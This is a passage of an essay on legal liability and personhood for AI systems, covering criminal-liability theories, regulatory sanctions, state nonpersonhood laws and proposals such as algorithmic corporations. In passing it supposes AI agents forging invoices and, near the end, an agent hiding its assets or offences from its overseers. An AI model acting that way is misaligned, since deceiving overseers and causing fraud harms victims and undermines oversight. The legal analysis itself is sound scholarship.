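Criminal law is the most demanding test of whether a machine can be responsible, since a conviction condemns the offender as well as costing money. Gabriel Hallevy argued for prosecuting machines in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Sometimes, he says, the machine is only an innocent tool, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and the programmer or user is the offender. Sometimes the offence is a natural and probable consequence of what people designed the machine to do, and they are liable because they should have foreseen it. But he thinks the machine can also be directly liable.

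Hallevy argues that a machine can be directly liable for a crime. A crime normally requires a prohibited act and a mental element such as knowledge or intent. A robot performs an act when it moves its arm, and he thinks it has knowledge and intent in the sense criminal law needs if it takes in information through its sensors, processes it and pursues an aim. The law does not require an offender to be creative, to love anyone or to have a conscience, so he sees no reason to require more of a machine. He would also let machines use versions of the existing defences, so that one with a software virus might plead something like intoxication.

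The objection that a machine's liability would shield people from their own doesn't apply to Hallevy's proposal, because he says it would add to the programmer's and the user's liability. His argument is weaker on intent. Courts infer intent from behaviour because they assume that the defendant has a mind like other people's, and whether a machine has such a mind is in dispute.

Abbott and Sarch are more cautious in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that one can't dismiss punishing an AI system as a confusion, like hitting a computer when it crashes. A legislature could attribute a developer's mental state to the system, much as the law attributes an employee's to a company, or create offences that need no mental element. Convicting an AI system might also reassure victims and give developers a reason to take more care. The paper focuses mainly on cases where no human crime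 explains the harm, because in other cases prosecutors can charge the human.

Even in those cases, they conclude that punishing the machine is the wrong choice. Punishment would probably require giving the machine legal personality, which might lead to claims for rights, and the burden would fall on owners and developers who may have done nothing wrong. They prefer modest changes to the law that governs people, such as new offences for reckless design or use, combined with wider civil liability. They also suggest that the law could require a designated person to be responsible for a system, which comes close to a compulsory blank check.

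The disagreement is mostly about whether machines need to be convicted. Hallevy asks whether a machine can satisfy the definition of a crime, while Abbott and Sarch ask whether convicting it would make anyone better off. Their conclusion that it is unnecessary seems right at present, because if the aim is to deter the developer, it is simpler to threaten the developer directly.

### What regulators and legislatures do

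Several existing legal measures look like sanctions on machines. One is the US Federal Trade Commission's practice, since 2019, of making some companies destroy algorithms as well as data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The Commission did this because Everalbum had obtained the pictures deceptively and should not profit from them, not because of anything the models had done.

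Suspending a driverless permit comes closer to sanctioning a machine, because it resembles suspending a dangerous driver's license. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to the company Cruise, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the risk to the public and partly because it thought Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Every Cruise robotaxi in the state had to stop driving without a human on board, which makes sense if they all run the same software. But the permits belonged to Cruise, and the complaint about misrepresentation could only be about people.

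A bill introduced in the Tennessee General Assembly (2026) to restrict how people may train AI would have let a court order a defendant to stop operating a system until it was corrected, and to retrain it. Such an order would have resembled a sentence of rehabilitation for the machine, although it would have been addressed to the defendant. The clause seems to have been dropped. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the act that the governor signed in May 2026 calls for a report by January 2027.

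Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so Air Canada's argument would fail there. The defendant may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and a victim of the kind of accident Matthias described might still lose.

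The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive helps that victim more. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for injury and some damage to property and data caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Liability under the directive therefore does not establish who is to blame. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can also be liable for defects that arise later. Claimants who face excessive technical difficulty may benefit from a presumption in their favour. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

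| Measure | What happens to the machine | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order to delete a model | The company destroys it | The company that built it |
| Suspended driverless permit | The whole fleet stops | The operator |
| Tennessee's retraining clause (not enacted, it seems) | New training | The defendant |
| California's AB 316 | Nothing | Developers, modifiers and users whom a claimant sues |
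| EU product liability rules | Nothing | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers or others in the supply chain |

### Laws against machine personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first of these laws to Idaho in 2022, where the sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person", although the state is often listed among these states.

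The movement has grown since. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws, and reports that Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, algorithms and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its code (FastDemocracy). The sponsors mostly talk about rights. The Oklahoma sponsor told a reporter that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

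A legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it objects that they close the question permanently. Liebman's more interesting objection is that lawyers have long treated a legal person as anything that bears legal rights or duties, which is how companies and ships came to qualify. The sponsor of Utah's law said that it equated personhood with being human, but companies remain persons under it.

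The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026, shows that this exception matters for the shield objection. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and void any attempt to hold one liable. The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for the harm it caused, and the developer would be liable only for a defect or negligence. Labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone from responsibility.

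Under these terms, the furniture shop would be the first to be held liable for the forged invoices, although it could not have known about a tendency that showed up in one run out of fifty. The bank would have to prove a defect to hold the developer liable. The bill also protects a parent company unless the claimant can show, for example, that it deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money or used the corporate structure to deflect liability. Even with electronic persons banned, a developer could therefore put its agents into an ordinary company with few assets and escape liability if no one could prove why it had done so.

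### Giving a machine something to lose

By contrast, some recent proposals would create a legal entity that courts can sanction. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately. A society could require an AI agent to pay for broken contracts without giving it a vote or a right to life, and without deciding whether it is conscious.

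Their approach is most attractive where no human is available. Suppose the owner of a trading agent dies, and the agent keeps trading and paying for its own computing. A sanction on the agent can't shield its owner, because there is no owner left. Maritime law has long let courts seize a ship that damages a harbour and sell it to pay the claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise freeze the agent's account. But nobody infers from the seizure that the ship was to blame, so the comparison supports liability for machines better than it supports moral responsibility.

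*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new type of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI agents would run and humans would own. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. This would solve part of the problem of copies, because a victim could sue the corporation without finding out which copy had acted. The agents would have reason to avoid a judgment against the corporation, because it would reduce the funds they need for their goals. The human owners would also lose money, so they would have reason to watch the agents.

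Such a corporation could still have too little money to pay for the harm, so the law would have to require enough capital or insurance. If the twelve frauds a year had to be insured in full, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $480,000, and the developer would again find it cheaper to spend $100,000 on checks. But this incentive comes from the insurance and would be the same if the law treated the agent as a product. The corporation adds a penalty that the agent itself might notice.

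That addition has a drawback similar to the one *Governing AI Agents* identified in making agents care about their freedom. An agent with money to protect might hide its assets or its offences, as people do, because its overseers had given it a motive to.

Legislatures may prevent the experiment. The Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a director or manager of a company, and would attribute everything an agent earned to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If that person had died, it is unclear whom the trading agent's victims could sue.
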